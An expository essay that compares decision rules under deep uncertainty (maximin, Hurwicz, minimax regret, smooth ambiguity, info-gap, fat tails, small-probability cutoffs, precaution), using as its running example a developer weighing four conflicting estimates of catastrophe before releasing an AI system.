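Structured elicitation tries to improve the estimates themselves. One example is the IDEA protocol (Investigate, Discuss, Estimate, Aggregate), which Hemming sets out step by step in *The IDEA Protocol and performance weighting for expert elicitation*. A diverse group of experts first study the problem separately and give private estimates. They then see how their answers compare and discuss the differences with a facilitator. Finally, each gives a second anonymous estimate, and the organisers combine these. In the version described in *Eliciting improved quantitative judgements using the IDEA protocol*, experts give lower and upper limits as well as a best estimate.

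The private first round keeps a confident speaker from anchoring everyone's estimates, and the discussion lets people share evidence and discover that they have been answering different questions. Hanea, McBride and colleagues (2017) tested the protocol on geopolitical events in *Investigate Discuss Estimate Aggregate for structured expert judgement* and reported that it performed well against the alternatives they tried. Discussion is less likely to close a gap between estimates that comes from different views of the world, as the long exchanges between the concerned and sceptical groups on AI risk showed.

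### From common events to rare ones

Success on calibration questions is only indirect evidence of skill at estimating the probability of rare catastrophes. *Mathematically aggregating experts' predictions of possible futures* notes that the results favouring performance weights all come from measurable quantities, not event probabilities. Checking event probabilities directly takes far more cases. Under the rule for failure-free tests, rejecting an estimate of 1 in 100 would take about 300 comparable releases without a catastrophe, and rejecting 1 in 10,000 would take about 30,000.

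Some of the skill probably carries over. Cooke and colleagues shuffled experts' answers at random within each panel and found that chance could not produce the differences in performance they had seen, so some people are consistently better than others at judging how much they know. That skill should help with the measurable parts of a hazard, such as how long specialists would need to remove a system's restrictions. But an analyst can estimate those parts very well and still leave out the step that causes the disaster, as the designers of Castle Bravo did with lithium-7.

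Published averages for AI have less support than this. The Delphi study's mean probability of a catastrophe from dangerous AI capabilities within five years was 21.5 percent, with a 95 percent confidence interval of 16.9 to 26.4. The interval describes uncertainty about the panel's average, and individual experts' estimates may be much further apart. *Prioritization of Risks from Artificial Intelligence* cautions that such figures summarise what experts believe and are not calibrated frequencies. Its data are public, so readers can calculate a median instead.

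## Decision rules that do not need a single probability

A developer who can't decide how to weight the four analysts can keep all their estimates and use a decision rule that works on the whole set. In decision theory, a set of probabilities contains every value the decision-maker is unwilling to rule out.

If every estimate in the set favours the same option, the developer can choose it. *Objective and Subjective Rationality* reserves the term "objectively rational" for choices that pass this test. Neither option passes in the release example, because under the three lower estimates releasing is worth 900 to 999 million dollars more than waiting, but under the highest it is worth 9 billion dollars less. The developer therefore needs another rule, and the available rules differ mainly in how much weight they give to the 9 billion dollar difference.

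### Maximin expected utility

The most cautious rule is to judge each option by its lowest expected value across the set, and then take the option whose lowest value is highest. If C is the set of probabilities and u measures how good each outcome is:

Value of an option = the minimum, over all P in C, of E_P[u(option)]

Early release has a score of −9 billion dollars and waiting has a score of zero, so the developer waits. Early release would have to be worth more than 10 billion dollars to change the decision.

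The idea goes back to the statistician Abraham Wald, who in 1950 thought a worst-case solution reasonable when a probability distribution "does not exist or is unknown to the experimenter". A decision-maker who applied worst-case reasoning directly to outcomes would wait even if all four analysts put the chance of catastrophe at 10⁻¹², because the worst outcome of releasing would still be a trillion-dollar catastrophe. If she compared the options by their worst expected value instead, the analysts' estimates could affect her decision.

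Gilboa and Schmeidler (1986), in *Maxmin Expected Utility with a Non-Unique Prior*, gave axioms for this version. They started from a puzzle that Daniel Ellsberg published in 1961. Urn A holds 50 black and 50 red balls, and urn B holds 100 black and red balls in unknown proportions. A person wins 100 dollars for correctly betting on the colour of a ball drawn from one of the urns. Many people don't care which colour they bet on but prefer urn A for either. No single probability fits those choices, because preferring A for black implies that black has less than an even chance in B, preferring A for red implies the same about red, and the two chances must add up to one. A set of probabilities can fit them if people judge each bet by its lowest expected winnings. If the chance of black in B could be anything from 0 to 1, the lowest expected winnings from B are zero for either colour, compared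 with 50 dollars from A.

Under the independence axiom of standard expected-utility theory, if you prefer one option to another, you should still prefer it after mixing both with the same third option. Hedging breaks this axiom because it can combine two poor bets into a good one. Someone who tosses a coin to decide which colour to bet on in urn B has an even chance of winning, whatever the urn holds. Gilboa and Schmeidler therefore require independence only when the third option gives the same result in every state of the world. They add an axiom of uncertainty aversion, which requires a mixture of two equally good options to be at least as good as either. With some ordinary requirements, such as consistent rankings, these axioms hold exactly when a person maximises the minimum expected utility over some set of probability distributions.

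The theorem doesn't specify which set. A developer who accepts every axiom still has to decide whether the estimate of 10⁻² belongs in it.

### The Hurwicz rule

Leonid Hurwicz, an economist who later shared a Nobel prize for other work, proposed a less pessimistic rule in 1951. The decision-maker chooses a weight w for the worst case and gives the rest to the best case:

Score = w × worst value + (1 − w) × best value

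Releasing beats waiting if its score is above zero. In millions of dollars, the break-even weight is:

w × (−9,000) + (1 − w) × 999 = 0
w = 999 / 9,999 ≈ 0.10

The developer should release only if the worst case gets less than about 10 percent of the weight. With equal weights, releasing scores about −4 billion dollars.

Hurwicz intended his rule for situations with no probabilities. Economists later applied it to expected values over a set of probabilities. *Decision Making under Uncertainty* (2020) presents a version as a game in which two players each pick a probability from the set and the decision-maker uses a weighted average of their picks. If one player always picks the worst value and the other the best, the average in the release example is w × 10⁻² + (1 − w) × 10⁻⁶, where w is the weight on the worst value. At w = 10 percent, the average is about 1 in 1,000, the break-even probability.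 The most worried analyst needed about the same weight to change the decision under a weighted arithmetic mean.

The estimates of 10⁻⁵ and 10⁻⁴ make no difference to the score. As *Hurwicz's Criterion of Realism and decision-making under massive uncertainty* (2020) explains, Hurwicz was less interested in his formula than in showing that this result follows from axioms that look harmless. One is that it shouldn't matter which possibility has which payoff. Another is that merging two possibilities shouldn't matter if they have the same payoff under each option.

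Suppose there are three possibilities. One option pays (bad, bad, good) and the other pays (good, good, bad). Merging the first two possibilities leaves a choice between (bad, good) and (good, bad), which differ only in how the possibilities are labelled. So two bad payoffs and one good are worth the same as two good payoffs and one bad. One bad, one middling and one good payoff must also be worth the same, since the middling payoff is no worse than bad and no better than good.

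For the developer, this would make three analysts at 10⁻² and one at 10⁻⁶ equivalent to one at 10⁻² and three at 10⁻⁶. That is defensible under complete ignorance, where splitting one hypothesis into two shouldn't give it extra weight. It seems wrong when the analysts have given their reasons. The axioms are also close to contradicting each other. An option with outcomes good, good, bad is better than one with outcomes good, bad, bad in one possibility and worse in none. Anyone who prefers such improvements has to give up one of the other axioms. A commenter on the post drew the natural conclusion that someone who refuses to assign probabilities has no principled way to weigh the cases in the middle.

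### Minimax regret

Regret is how much worse an option does than the best available option would have done, given how things really are. Leonard Savage proposed in the early 1950s that a decision-maker should choose the option whose largest possible regret is smallest. Manski (2026), in *Coping with Inductive Risk When Theories are Underdetermined*, writes the rule for an option c, a state of the world s and a value w(c, s) as:

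Choose c to minimise the maximum, over s, of [best w available in s − w(c, s)]

Here each analyst's estimate serves as a state.

| Correct estimate | Regret from releasing | Regret from waiting |
|---|---|---|
| 10⁻⁶ | 0 | 999 million dollars |
| 10⁻⁵ | 0 | 990 million dollars |
| 10⁻⁴ | 0 | 900 million dollars |
| 10⁻² | 9 billion dollars | 0 |
| Largest regret | 9 billion dollars | 999 million dollars |

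The developer also waits under minimax regret. Unlike maximin, this rule counts the billion dollars lost by waiting, but that loss is too small to change the decision. If early release were worth 7 billion dollars, its worst expected value would be −3 billion, and a maximin developer would still wait. A minimax-regret developer would release, because waiting could cost almost 7 billion and releasing could cost only 3 billion.

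With two options, minimax regret makes the same choice as the Hurwicz rule with equal weights. Both match the choice from expected value calculated at the midpoint between the lowest and highest probabilities, about 0.5 percent here. With more options, the three rules may no longer agree.

Manski recommends minimax regret for public decisions when the evidence fits several theories and nobody has good grounds for choosing one. Climate scientists have several dozen models but no agreed way to rank them, and they usually merge the results into one projection. In 2021 Manski and two colleagues instead treated every credible model as possibly correct and used minimax regret to balance the cost of cutting emissions against the damage from warming.

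### Releasing to a tenth of the users

Regret also gives a reason to choose a partial release. Let z be the system's exposure as a share of full release, so that z = 0 means waiting and z = 1 means releasing to everyone. If the benefit and the expected loss are both proportional to exposure, the expected value is z(B − pL).

If the lowest estimate is correct, full release would have been best, and the developer misses out on (1 − z) × 999 million dollars. If the highest is correct, waiting would have been best, and the regret is z × 9,000 million. Raising z makes the regret smaller in one case and larger in the other, so the maximum is lowest where the two are equal:

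(1 − z) × 999 = z × 9,000
z = 999 / 9,999 ≈ 0.10

The developer should release to about 10 percent of full exposure. (The middle estimates don't affect this, because their regrets at that point are lower.) In general, if G is the largest expected gain from full release and H is the largest expected loss, Manski's formula for dividing a population between two treatments becomes:

z = G / (G + H)

The fraction equals the break-even weight in the Hurwicz rule because both balance the same two amounts. The largest regret falls to GH / (G + H), the general formula in *Identification and Statistical Decision Theory* (2022). Here that is 899 million dollars, only 10 percent less than the regret from waiting. Partial release helps far more when the possible gain and loss are similar. If both were 1 billion dollars, releasing to half the users would halve the largest regret.

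Manski argues for dividing a population in this way because it balances two kinds of error. A developer who maximises expected value with a single probability would never need to divide it, because expected value is linear in z, so releasing to everyone or to no one is always at least as good as releasing to some. A maximin developer wouldn't release to anyone, since any exposure makes the worst case worse than zero.

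The 10 percent depends heavily on the assumption that harm scales with exposure. If the developer lets a tenth of its users download the model's weights (the numbers that make up the trained system), any of them can pass copies to everyone else, and nobody can undo the release. The release then carries the full danger for a tenth of the benefit. On the highest estimate, the regret would be nearly 10 billion dollars, and the developer should wait.

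Harm could also rise faster than exposure, for instance if a catastrophe required many copies of the system to interact. If the expected loss grew with the square of exposure, the same method would give a release to about 31 percent. The danger also depends on who gets access. Vetted organisations might make up a tenth of the users and account for far less than a tenth of the danger, while an open waiting list might attract the people most eager to misuse the system.

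Sometimes a decision-maker can't divide a population between options. *Econometrics For Decision Making* (2019) gives the example of laws or norms that require equal treatment of equals. The choice is then all or nothing, and minimax regret favours whichever option would have received more than half of the population, which for the release is waiting.

### Smooth ambiguity aversion

Under maximin, an estimate either belongs to the set or doesn't, and the worst member determines an option's score. Klibanoff, Marinacci and Mukerji (2005), in *A Smooth Model of Decision Making under Ambiguity*, let the decision-maker give each probability a weight as well. One of their examples is a manager whose experts report different chances of success for a venture and who has some opinion about each expert's credibility. If μᵢ is the weight on estimate i and Eᵢ is the option's expected utility under it:

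Value = μ₁φ(E₁) + μ₂φ(E₂) + …

If φ is a straight line, the rule is the same as ordinary expected utility with a weighted arithmetic mean of the probabilities. If φ is concave (it flattens as it rises), low values of Eᵢ count for more than high ones. A cautious decision-maker can therefore reject an option that is good on average but terrible under one of the estimates.

With equal weights, the straight line gives −1.5 billion dollars, which already favors waiting, and concavity strengthens that case. Concavity can change the decision if the developer instead gives the highest estimate a weight of 5 percent and splits the rest equally among the others. A convenient concave function is φ(x) = −(1/a)e^(−ax), where x is in billions of dollars and a larger a means more aversion to ambiguity (uncertainty about which probability is right).

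| a, per billion dollars | Certain amount as good as releasing | Better option |
|---|---|---|
| 0 (straight line) | +465 million dollars | Release |
| 0.1 | +143 million dollars | Release |
| 0.2 | −413 million dollars | Wait |
| 0.5 | −3.3 billion dollars | Wait |
| Without limit | −9 billion dollars | Wait |

The switch comes at a ≈ 0.13. At a = 0.2, an extra dollar of expected value counts about seven times as much if the highest estimate is correct as it does if the lowest is correct. The last row is maximin, which Klibanoff and colleagues describe as an extreme case of their model.

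Klibanoff and colleagues present the separation of beliefs from attitudes as a main advantage of the smooth model. When a maximin developer uses a wider set than a regulator does, nobody can tell whether the developer has different information or is more cautious. In the smooth model, the weights represent the information and the curve represents the caution. The economist Larry Epstein disputed the model in 2010 with Ellsberg-style thought experiments. Klibanoff and colleagues replied in *On the Smooth Ambiguity Model* that the model handles these experiments naturally and that the experiments don't undermine the separation.

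For the release, the smooth model requires the same weights that the developer couldn't settle when pooling the estimates. *Model and Predictive Uncertainty* (Denti and Pomatto, 2022) provides new axioms for the model and studies the special case in which the decision-maker believes that data could reveal the true probabilities. That belief suits a repeated gamble much better than a catastrophe whose yearly probability would take thousands of years to check. The model is still useful to someone who can offer rough weights but doesn't trust them enough to treat them like the odds in a lottery.

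### Info-gap theory

Yakov Ben-Haim's info-gap theory starts from a best estimate and a result that the decision-maker requires, and asks how far the estimate can be wrong before the plan falls short. If p̂ is the estimated probability and r is the required expected value, the release can tolerate a true probability up to k times p̂, where:

k = (B − r) / (p̂L)

Suppose the developer starts from the geometric mean of the four estimates, 5.6 × 10⁻⁵, and requires only that releasing be no worse than waiting (r = 0). The estimate could then be 18 times too low (k = 18) before the plan failed to meet that requirement. If the developer requires a gain of at least 500 million dollars, k falls to 9.

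Ben-Haim's method favours the option that can tolerate the larger error in the probability estimate and still achieve a required result, r. In this example, r determines the choice. Waiting is worth zero whatever the probability, so if r is 0, waiting can never fail and is always the more robust choice. If r is 500 million, waiting falls short even if the estimate is exactly right, so the developer releases.

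The operations researcher Moshe Sniedovich has called the theory "voodoo decision theory". He argues that under severe uncertainty the starting estimate is likely to be badly wrong, so examining values near it reveals little about the full range of possibilities. He also showed that the calculation can be written as a maximin problem. Ben-Haim rejects that description because he aims to meet a requirement rather than find the best worst case, which may not exist if the uncertainty is unbounded.

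Sniedovich's main objection applies fully here, because the highest estimate is about 180 times the geometric mean and an analysis that stops at a factor of 9 or 18 does not cover it. Still, many decision-makers have only a best available estimate, and it is useful to know that this estimate could be 18 times too low without changing the decision. The developer can report that margin without using info-gap theory to make the decision.

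### One extreme estimate

The next table shows how the decision changes if the most worried analyst raises her estimate from 10⁻² to 10⁻¹, or withdraws. The smooth model gives her estimate a 5 percent weight, and info-gap theory uses the geometric mean and a required gain of 500 million dollars.

| Rule | Original estimates | Highest estimate is 10⁻¹ | Highest estimate deleted |
|---|---|---|---|
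| Maximin expected utility | Wait | Wait | Release |
| Hurwicz | Release if the worst case gets under 10% of the weight | Release if it gets under 1% | Release |
| Minimax regret, all or nothing | Wait | Wait | Release |
| Minimax regret, partial release possible | Release to 10% | Release to 1% | Release to everyone |
| Smooth ambiguity aversion | Release if a is below 0.13 | Wait | Release |
| Info-gap | Release; tolerates a factor of 9 | Release; tolerates a factor of 5 | Release; tolerates a factor of 50 |

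Maximin and minimax regret both depend on whether one person's estimate is included in the set. An analyst can stop a project just by getting a high estimate included, and a developer who wants to proceed only has to get it excluded. It is therefore important to decide who may submit estimates, and what reasons they must give, before anyone sees the numbers.

The arithmetic mean has a similar weakness, but someone who averages can give a weak argument a small weight. *Weighted Sets of Probabilities and Minimax Weighted Expected Regret* (2013) applies this idea to regret by multiplying the regret under each probability by a weight. If the three lower estimates each have a weight of 1, the developer should release when the highest has a weight below 0.11. Like the smooth model, this rule requires weights that the developer may not have.

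### Adding an option that nobody takes

Suppose that the developer lists a third option, releasing the system with its restrictions removed. This would earn 15 billion dollars, and every analyst thinks it ten times as likely to cause a catastrophe as the normal release. The regrets, in billions of dollars, are now:

| Correct estimate for normal release | Normal release | Waiting | Unrestricted release |
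|---|---|---|---|
| 10⁻⁶ | 13.99 | 14.99 | 0 |
| 10⁻⁵ | 13.91 | 14.90 | 0 |
| 10⁻⁴ | 13.10 | 14.00 | 0 |
| 10⁻² | 9.00 | 0 | 85.00 |
| Largest regret | 13.99 | 14.99 | 85.00 |

Unrestricted release is by far the worst option under minimax regret, and the developer doesn't choose it. But adding it to the list makes normal release rank above waiting, even though the probabilities and the values of the two original options haven't changed.

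Maximin, the Hurwicz rule and the smooth model avoid this problem because they score each option separately. A defender of minimax regret can reply that regret compares an option with what was possible, so a new possibility ought to affect it. If the unrestricted system might have been safe and worth 15 billion dollars, waiting gives up more than it seemed to. That reply is coherent, but the rule still gives whoever writes the list of options a way to control the decision. Leaving out options that nobody would seriously take would help, if someone other than the developer checks the list.

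### Information that makes things worse

A person who uses a set of probabilities can also have reason to refuse free information. Suppose that a ticket costs 40 dollars and pays 100 dollars if a fair coin lands heads. Its expected value is +10 dollars, so a maximin decision-maker buys it. Before she does, a friend tosses the coin out of sight, draws a ball from Ellsberg's urn B, and offers to tell her whether the two match. Heads matches black, and tails matches red. If q is the share of black balls in the urn, the chance of heads given a match is:

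0.5q / (0.5q + 0.5(1 − q)) = q

The chance of heads given a mismatch is 1 − q. Because q could be anything from 0 to 1, her new probability of heads could also be anything from 0 to 1, whichever answer she hears. The worst expected value of the ticket becomes −40 dollars, so she refuses it. Philosophers and statisticians call this widening of the probability range "dilation". If she foresees it, she should be willing to pay her friend almost 10 dollars to keep quiet.

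Her choices are also inconsistent over time. Before hearing the answer, she prefers the plan of buying the ticket whatever her friend tells her, because it is worth +10 dollars for every value of q. After either answer, she abandons the plan. (Under minimax regret she would still buy, because refusing could cost her 60 dollars and buying only 40.)

One reply is that she should choose a complete plan at the start and stick to it. The information then does no harm, but once she has heard it, she has to act against what maximin would recommend. Economists have identified sets of probabilities for which later choices always match the original plan. Whether a set qualifies depends on the order in which information will arrive, so she might have to add probabilities that her evidence doesn't support.

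Minimax regret does not always favor using the available data. *Minimax regret treatment rules with finite samples* (2026) examines choices between two treatments when the decision maker cares about a quantile of the outcomes, such as the median, instead of the average. In some of these cases, every possible rule has the same maximum regret, including rules that ignore the sample. Maximin has the same shortcoming in those cases.

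Maximin and minimax regret give very different values for the test proposed in the register entry, in which independent specialists try to remove the system's restrictions. If the test would settle for certain whether the highest estimate is correct, a developer using maximin would still pay nothing for it in advance, because in the worst case the test confirms that estimate and the developer waits, as it would have done anyway. A developer using minimax regret would pay up to 999 million dollars, and one maximising expected value with equal weights would pay up to 722 million. Maximin is a poor guide for a developer that could settle the central dispute, because it gives no reason to spend any money on doing so.

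### The case for a single probability

In 2010 the philosopher Adam Elga argued in *Subjective Probabilities Should Be Sharp* that rational people can't use sets of probabilities. He imagined two bets on some proposition H, offered one right after the other to someone who knows that both are coming. Bet A loses 10 dollars if H is true and wins 15 if it is false. Bet B reverses these payoffs. Taking both guarantees a profit of 5 dollars, so refusing both is foolish.

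Someone with a single probability p for H never refuses both bets, because bet A has a positive expected value if p is below 0.6, bet B has one if p is above 0.4, and every p meets at least one of those conditions. But if someone's set of probabilities for H runs from 0.1 to 0.9, each bet has a worst expected value of −$7.50, so a maximin decision-maker who considers the bets separately refuses both.

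The natural reply is that she should consider the bets together. If she looks ahead, she can see that accepting A will make B attractive, since the pair pays 5 dollars whether or not H is true. Elga rejected replies of this kind. He thought that turning down A changes neither her wealth nor her beliefs about H, so it shouldn't affect whether she may refuse B.

That objection seems weaker against an organisation, which can adopt a policy for all its decisions and hold its staff to it. But judging projects one by one is still dangerous. Suppose that another company has already released the system in the example, and a government can spend 10 million dollars on an emergency programme that would reduce the loss in a catastrophe by 100 billion. If officials judge the programme alone, its worst case is a probability of 10⁻⁶, because it then saves only 100,000 dollars on average. They reject it,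 even though the government may have banned similar releases because the probability could be 10⁻². If officials instead compare the country's total expected losses, the worst case is 10⁻² with or without the programme. The programme reduces the expected loss in that case from 10 billion dollars to about 9 billion, so they approve it.

Bayesians, who hold that a rational person's uncertainty should take the form of definite probabilities, have a more general argument. Statisticians have proved that, under fairly broad conditions, if no other rule beats a decision rule in every case, then that rule maximises expected value under some definite weights or is a limit of rules that do. In the release example, a maximin developer acts as if the probability were 1 in 100, and a minimax-regret developer acts as if it were about 1 in 200. A Bayesian would ask them to defend those figures openly.

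Manski answers that a decision-maker may have no credible basis for any particular distribution, and that choosing one anyway produces what he calls "incredible certitude". He accepts that a decision made without one can be called reasonable but not optimal. He also points out that all these methods assume a complete list of the possible states. If none of the four analysts has thought of the real danger, neither a single probability nor a set of them will include it.

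Choosing without a single probability still requires judgment, because someone has to decide that 10⁻² is in the set and 10⁻¹ is out. But the developer can decide whether to wait without the definite figure that Bayesians demand. The developer only has to know whether the highest estimate should get more than about 10 percent of the weight. Someone who can say only that it should get between 20 and 60 percent has no single probability of catastrophe, yet waiting has the higher expected value across that whole range. If the range runs from 2 to 30 percent, the developer needs either better evidence or one of these rules.

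## Very large losses and very small probabilities

Every calculation for the release has so far put the loss in a catastrophe at exactly 1 trillion dollars, but nobody could know the cost of an unprecedented disaster that well. If the loss were 1 quadrillion dollars, a thousand times larger, the break-even probability would fall by the same factor, from 1 in 1,000 to 1 in 1,000,000. (At the 10 million dollars per life that US agencies use, a quadrillion dollars corresponds to 100 million deaths.)

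| Estimate of p | Value of releasing now if the loss is 1 trillion dollars | Value if the loss is 1 quadrillion dollars |
|---|---|---|
| 10⁻⁶ | +999 million dollars | 0 |
| 10⁻⁵ | +990 million dollars | −9 billion dollars |
| 10⁻⁴ | +900 million dollars | −99 billion dollars |
| 10⁻² | −9 billion dollars | −10 trillion dollars |

Three analysts now favour waiting, and the fourth is indifferent. Combining their estimates by arithmetic mean, geometric mean or median led to opposite decisions before, but all three methods now lead to waiting.

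A very large loss can change the decision even if it is unlikely. Suppose a catastrophe would have a 99 percent chance of costing 1 trillion dollars and a 1 percent chance of costing 1 quadrillion. Its expected cost is about 11 trillion dollars, so the break-even probability is about 1 in 11,000, and the analyst who puts the probability of catastrophe at 10⁻⁴ switches to waiting. A further 1 in 10,000 chance of a loss of 1 quintillion dollars would add another 100 trillion to the expected cost. If the series continues, with each loss a thousand times larger and a hundred times less likely than the last, the expected cost grows without limit.

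### The dismal theorem

The economist Martin Weitzman (2009), in *On Modeling and Interpreting the Economics of Catastrophic Climate Change*, argued that limited data can produce the same problem. Let C be future consumption as a share of today's, after any damage from climate change, and let Y be its natural logarithm. He writes:

Y = μ + sZ

Here μ is the average outcome, Z is a random shock and s is the spread of the outcomes. If Z follows a bell curve and s is known, the probability of a very large fall in Y shrinks faster than exponentially with the size of the fall. Statisticians call this a thin tail.

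But nobody knows s, so people have to estimate it from n observations, such as the results of past studies. Weitzman starts with a prior weight on each value of s proportional to 1/sᵏ, a form that doesn't depend on the units of measurement, and updates it on the observations. The forecast for Y is then an average of bell curves of every possible width. Very wide curves get little weight, but they supply most of the probability of extreme falls. For large falls, the probability density is proportional to:

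1 / |Y|ⁿ⁺ᵏ

This tail is fat, meaning it shrinks more slowly than exponentially. More observations make it thinner, but it remains fat after any finite number of them.

The last step is risk aversion. Economists commonly assume that an extra unit of consumption is worth C^(−η), where η measures risk aversion. If η is 2, halving someone's consumption makes an extra dollar worth four times as much to them. Since C = e^Y, this value grows exponentially as Y falls. Multiplying it by the probability density gives:

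e^(η|Y|) / |Y|ⁿ⁺ᵏ

The numerator eventually grows faster than the denominator for any n, so the expected value of an extra unit of future consumption is infinite. The expected loss of utility is also infinite when η is above 1. Taken literally, this result implies that society should give up almost all its income to reduce the danger slightly.

The infinity comes from extremely low levels of consumption. If n + k is 20 and η is 2, the ratio shrinks until |Y| reaches about 10, then grows. By that point consumption is about 1/22,000 of today's, and everyone would have starved long before.

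Weitzman expected this objection and set a floor on consumption, below which people die. He derived the floor from the amount society would pay to avoid a small chance of its own destruction. If η is 2 and civilisation is worth 100 times annual consumption per person, the floor is about 1 percent of today's consumption. If civilisation is worth 1,000 times, the floor is 0.1 percent, and the highest possible value of an extra unit of consumption rises from about 10,000 to about 1 million times its value today. The floor makes the answer finite, but the answer then depends on the value of civilisation, which nobody knows.

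### Capping the loss

William Nordhaus (2009), in *An Analysis of the Dismal Theorem*, accepted that Weitzman had made an important point about choosing distributions, but argued that many uncertain situations don't meet the theorem's conditions. He gave a simplified version of the argument in *Economic Policy in the Face of Severe Tail Events* (2010). If the probability density of consumption c near zero is proportional to cᵐ, the expected loss of utility is finite when m + 2 is greater than η. The loss is therefore finite with m = 1.5 and η = 2.5 but infinite with m = 1 and η = 3.5, though both tails are fat. He also looked at past collapses in consumption in two databases, and the tail didn't seem fat enough in either to produce the dismal result.

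Nordhaus's most effective example is an asteroid that we could deflect for 10 trillion dollars. Under the standard utility function with η above 1, if the asteroid would reduce consumption to zero, society should pay even at an impact probability of 10^(−1,000,000). He thought it more realistic to treat near-zero consumption as extremely bad but not infinitely bad.

Pindyck (2010), in *Fat Tails, Thin Tails, and Climate Change Policy*, worked out what a cap would do. In his simple model, warming of T degrees reduces consumption to 1/(1 + T) of its original level, which makes an extra unit worth (1 + T)² times as much. He compares a thin-tailed and a fat-tailed distribution for T, each with about a 10 percent chance of at least 4.5°C. His formulas give these expected values for an extra unit of consumption, compared with 1 if there is no warming:

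| Value stops rising at | Thin tail | Fat tail |
|---|---|---|
| 6°C | 11.2 | 9.0 |
| 10°C | 12.6 | 12.8 |
| 15°C | 13.0 | 17.0 |
| No cap | 13 | Infinite |

With a low cap, the thin-tailed distribution gives the stronger case for cutting emissions because it assigns more probability to moderate warming. The cap still matters a good deal with the fat-tailed distribution. Setting the cap to match Weitzman's two consumption floors, 1 percent and 0.1 percent of today's level, would give values of 63 and 298. But those floors correspond to 99°C and 999°C of warming in Pindyck's model, which is a good reason to set the cap lower.

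Millner (2013), in *On Welfare Frameworks and Catastrophic Climate Risks*, sorted criticisms of the dismal theorem into three kinds. Some critics said it had little relevance to policy, because an infinite value for the first small sacrifice doesn't mean that society should sacrifice everything. Others doubted that the tails were fat, and others objected to the utility function. Millner found that modified versions of the theorem could survive the first two criticisms. For example, if consumption would reach zero at some finite temperature, any chance of reaching that temperature makes the expected loss infinite when η is at least 1, even with a thin tail. The third criticism held up, but Millner showed that capping each person's utility doesn't always cap the loss for society, because some ways of combining preferences give enormous influence to the most risk-averse people.

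A decision-maker can reasonably reject the infinite loss, but must then choose a maximum loss and check whether the decision depends on it. If the developer in the release example counts 8 billion lives at 10 million dollars each, the maximum loss is 80 quadrillion dollars and the break-even probability is 1 in 80 million. Counting a trillion future people as well would lower the break-even probability to about 1 in 10 billion.

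### Pascal's mugging

Nordhaus's asteroid resembles a puzzle called Pascal's mugging. In the philosopher Nick Bostrom's 2009 version, a mugger who has forgotten his weapon asks Pascal to hand over his wallet in return for a much larger reward tomorrow. Pascal is almost certain the man is lying, but the mugger keeps raising the promised reward until its expected value is greater than the wallet's.

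Philosophers use "fanaticism" for the view that a tiny probability of a good enough outcome is better than any modest guaranteed benefit. Nick Beckstead and Teruji Thomas have shown that this view is hard to avoid, even though it sounds absurd. Most people would give up a guaranteed thousand happy years of life for a 99 percent chance of a million. Suppose they always accept a trade that lowers the probability by 1 percent of its current value and multiplies the years by a thousand. After about 2,300 such trades, they have a 1 in 10 billion chance of an unimaginably long life. Anyone who rejects this result has to refuse one of the trades or deny that a series of improvements must end in something better.

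A cap on utility gives a reason to refuse the gamble, because a thousand times more years eventually adds almost nothing. The drawback is that someone near the cap becomes nearly indifferent to how much worse a disaster gets. For example, if a billion deaths are already almost as bad as the cap allows, there is little reason to prevent seven billion more.

### Ignoring small probabilities

The other option is to treat probabilities below some cutoff as zero. In the eighteenth century the naturalist Buffon suggested 1 in 10,000, roughly the chance that a healthy 56-year-old man would die within a day, a risk he thought such men ignored. The philosopher Bradley Monton defended a cutoff in 2019 but put his own at about 1 in 2 quadrillion. Under the similar de minimis principle, risk regulators can disregard a sufficiently small risk.

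These cutoffs have very different effects on the release, and we can't determine which cutoff to use from the hazards themselves. Buffon's would exclude the two lowest estimates, even though the 10⁻⁵ estimate implies an expected loss of 10 billion dollars if a catastrophe costs a quadrillion. Monton's would keep all four, and even Fouchier's estimate of 1 in 33 billion for his influenza laboratory.

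People can also get below a cutoff by dividing a risk. A 1 in 1,000 chance of catastrophe per year is only about 1 in 365,000 per day, so a developer who asks for permission every day could stay below a cutoff of 1 in 100,000. Adding the small risks together before applying the cutoff would prevent this, but over enough days, people or projects, the total will exceed almost any cutoff.

Suppose a factory's pollution will certainly kill one person in a city of a million, but nobody can tell who. Each resident faces a 1 in a million risk, so a regulator who ignores each of those risks ignores a certain death. *Against the De Minimis Principle* (Björn Lundgren and Orri Stefánsson, 2020) argues that the principle of ignoring very small risks either permits mistakes like this or requires more information about combined risks than real people have.

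Petra Kosonen has shown that ignoring small probabilities also breaks the independence axiom of expected-utility theory. Suppose an operator ignores any probability below 1 in a million. She has a 1 in 100 chance of having to run a machine that has a 1 in 100,000 chance of exploding. Before she knows whether she will have to run it, the chance of an explosion is 1 in 10 million, so she won't pay for protection. If she then has to run it, the chance rises to 1 in 100,000 and she will pay. Kosonen argues that people with such preferences can accept a series of trades that leaves them worse off for certain. This is a stronger objection than that the cutoff is arbitrary, since any cutoff produces such reversals.

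Most of the probabilities people dispute in practice are too large for the decision to depend on these puzzles. Both groups' median estimates for human extinction from AI in the 2022 tournament were above 1 in 300. Weitzman roughly estimated a 5 percent chance of eventual warming of more than 10°C and a 1 percent chance of more than 20°C. People buy insurance against much less likely events. Even an official who starts with Fouchier's tiny estimate should arrive at a much higher one after allowing for the chance that Fouchier's argument might be flawed.

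Even when a catastrophe is fairly likely, a single action can have a tiny effect on its probability. One extra safeguard might reduce that probability by only 1 in 10 billion. An organisation that evaluates thousands of such safeguards would do better to judge them together.

### Precaution and its own dangers

Weitzman described his theorem as a strong form of a "generalized precautionary principle". The 1992 Rio Declaration gives a weak version of the ordinary principle, in which a lack of full scientific certainty is no reason to postpone cost-effective measures against serious or irreversible environmental damage. The 1998 Wingspread Statement gives a stronger version, which calls for precautions even where cause and effect aren't fully established and puts the burden of proof on whoever proposes the activity.

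The weak version is easy to accept but doesn't settle whether to release the system, because the analysts disagree about whether waiting is cost-effective. The developer can't prove that the system is safe, so the strong version requires it to wait, much as maximin would.

The legal scholar Cass Sunstein's main objection to the strong version is that precautions create risks too. A year's delay might postpone a medicine that would have stopped a pandemic, or let a less careful rival release its system first. If the principle applies to both options, it forbids releasing and waiting alike. To include the danger of waiting, let q be the probability of an equally large catastrophe caused by the delay. The developer should release when:

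p − q < B / L

For a trillion-dollar loss, the right-hand side is 1 in 1,000. If q is also 1 in 1,000, the break-even value of p doubles to 1 in 500. For a quadrillion-dollar loss, the right-hand side is only 1 in a million, so the decision depends almost entirely on whether p or q is larger, and both are poorly known. The size of the loss is then a reason for caution only if the cautious option is less likely to lead to such a loss.

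Pindyck also points out that strict precaution against every serious threat is impossible. If each of 12 possible catastrophes, considered alone, would justify spending 10 percent of GDP to prevent it, preventing all of them would cost 120 percent of GDP. Spending on some precautions leaves less for others.

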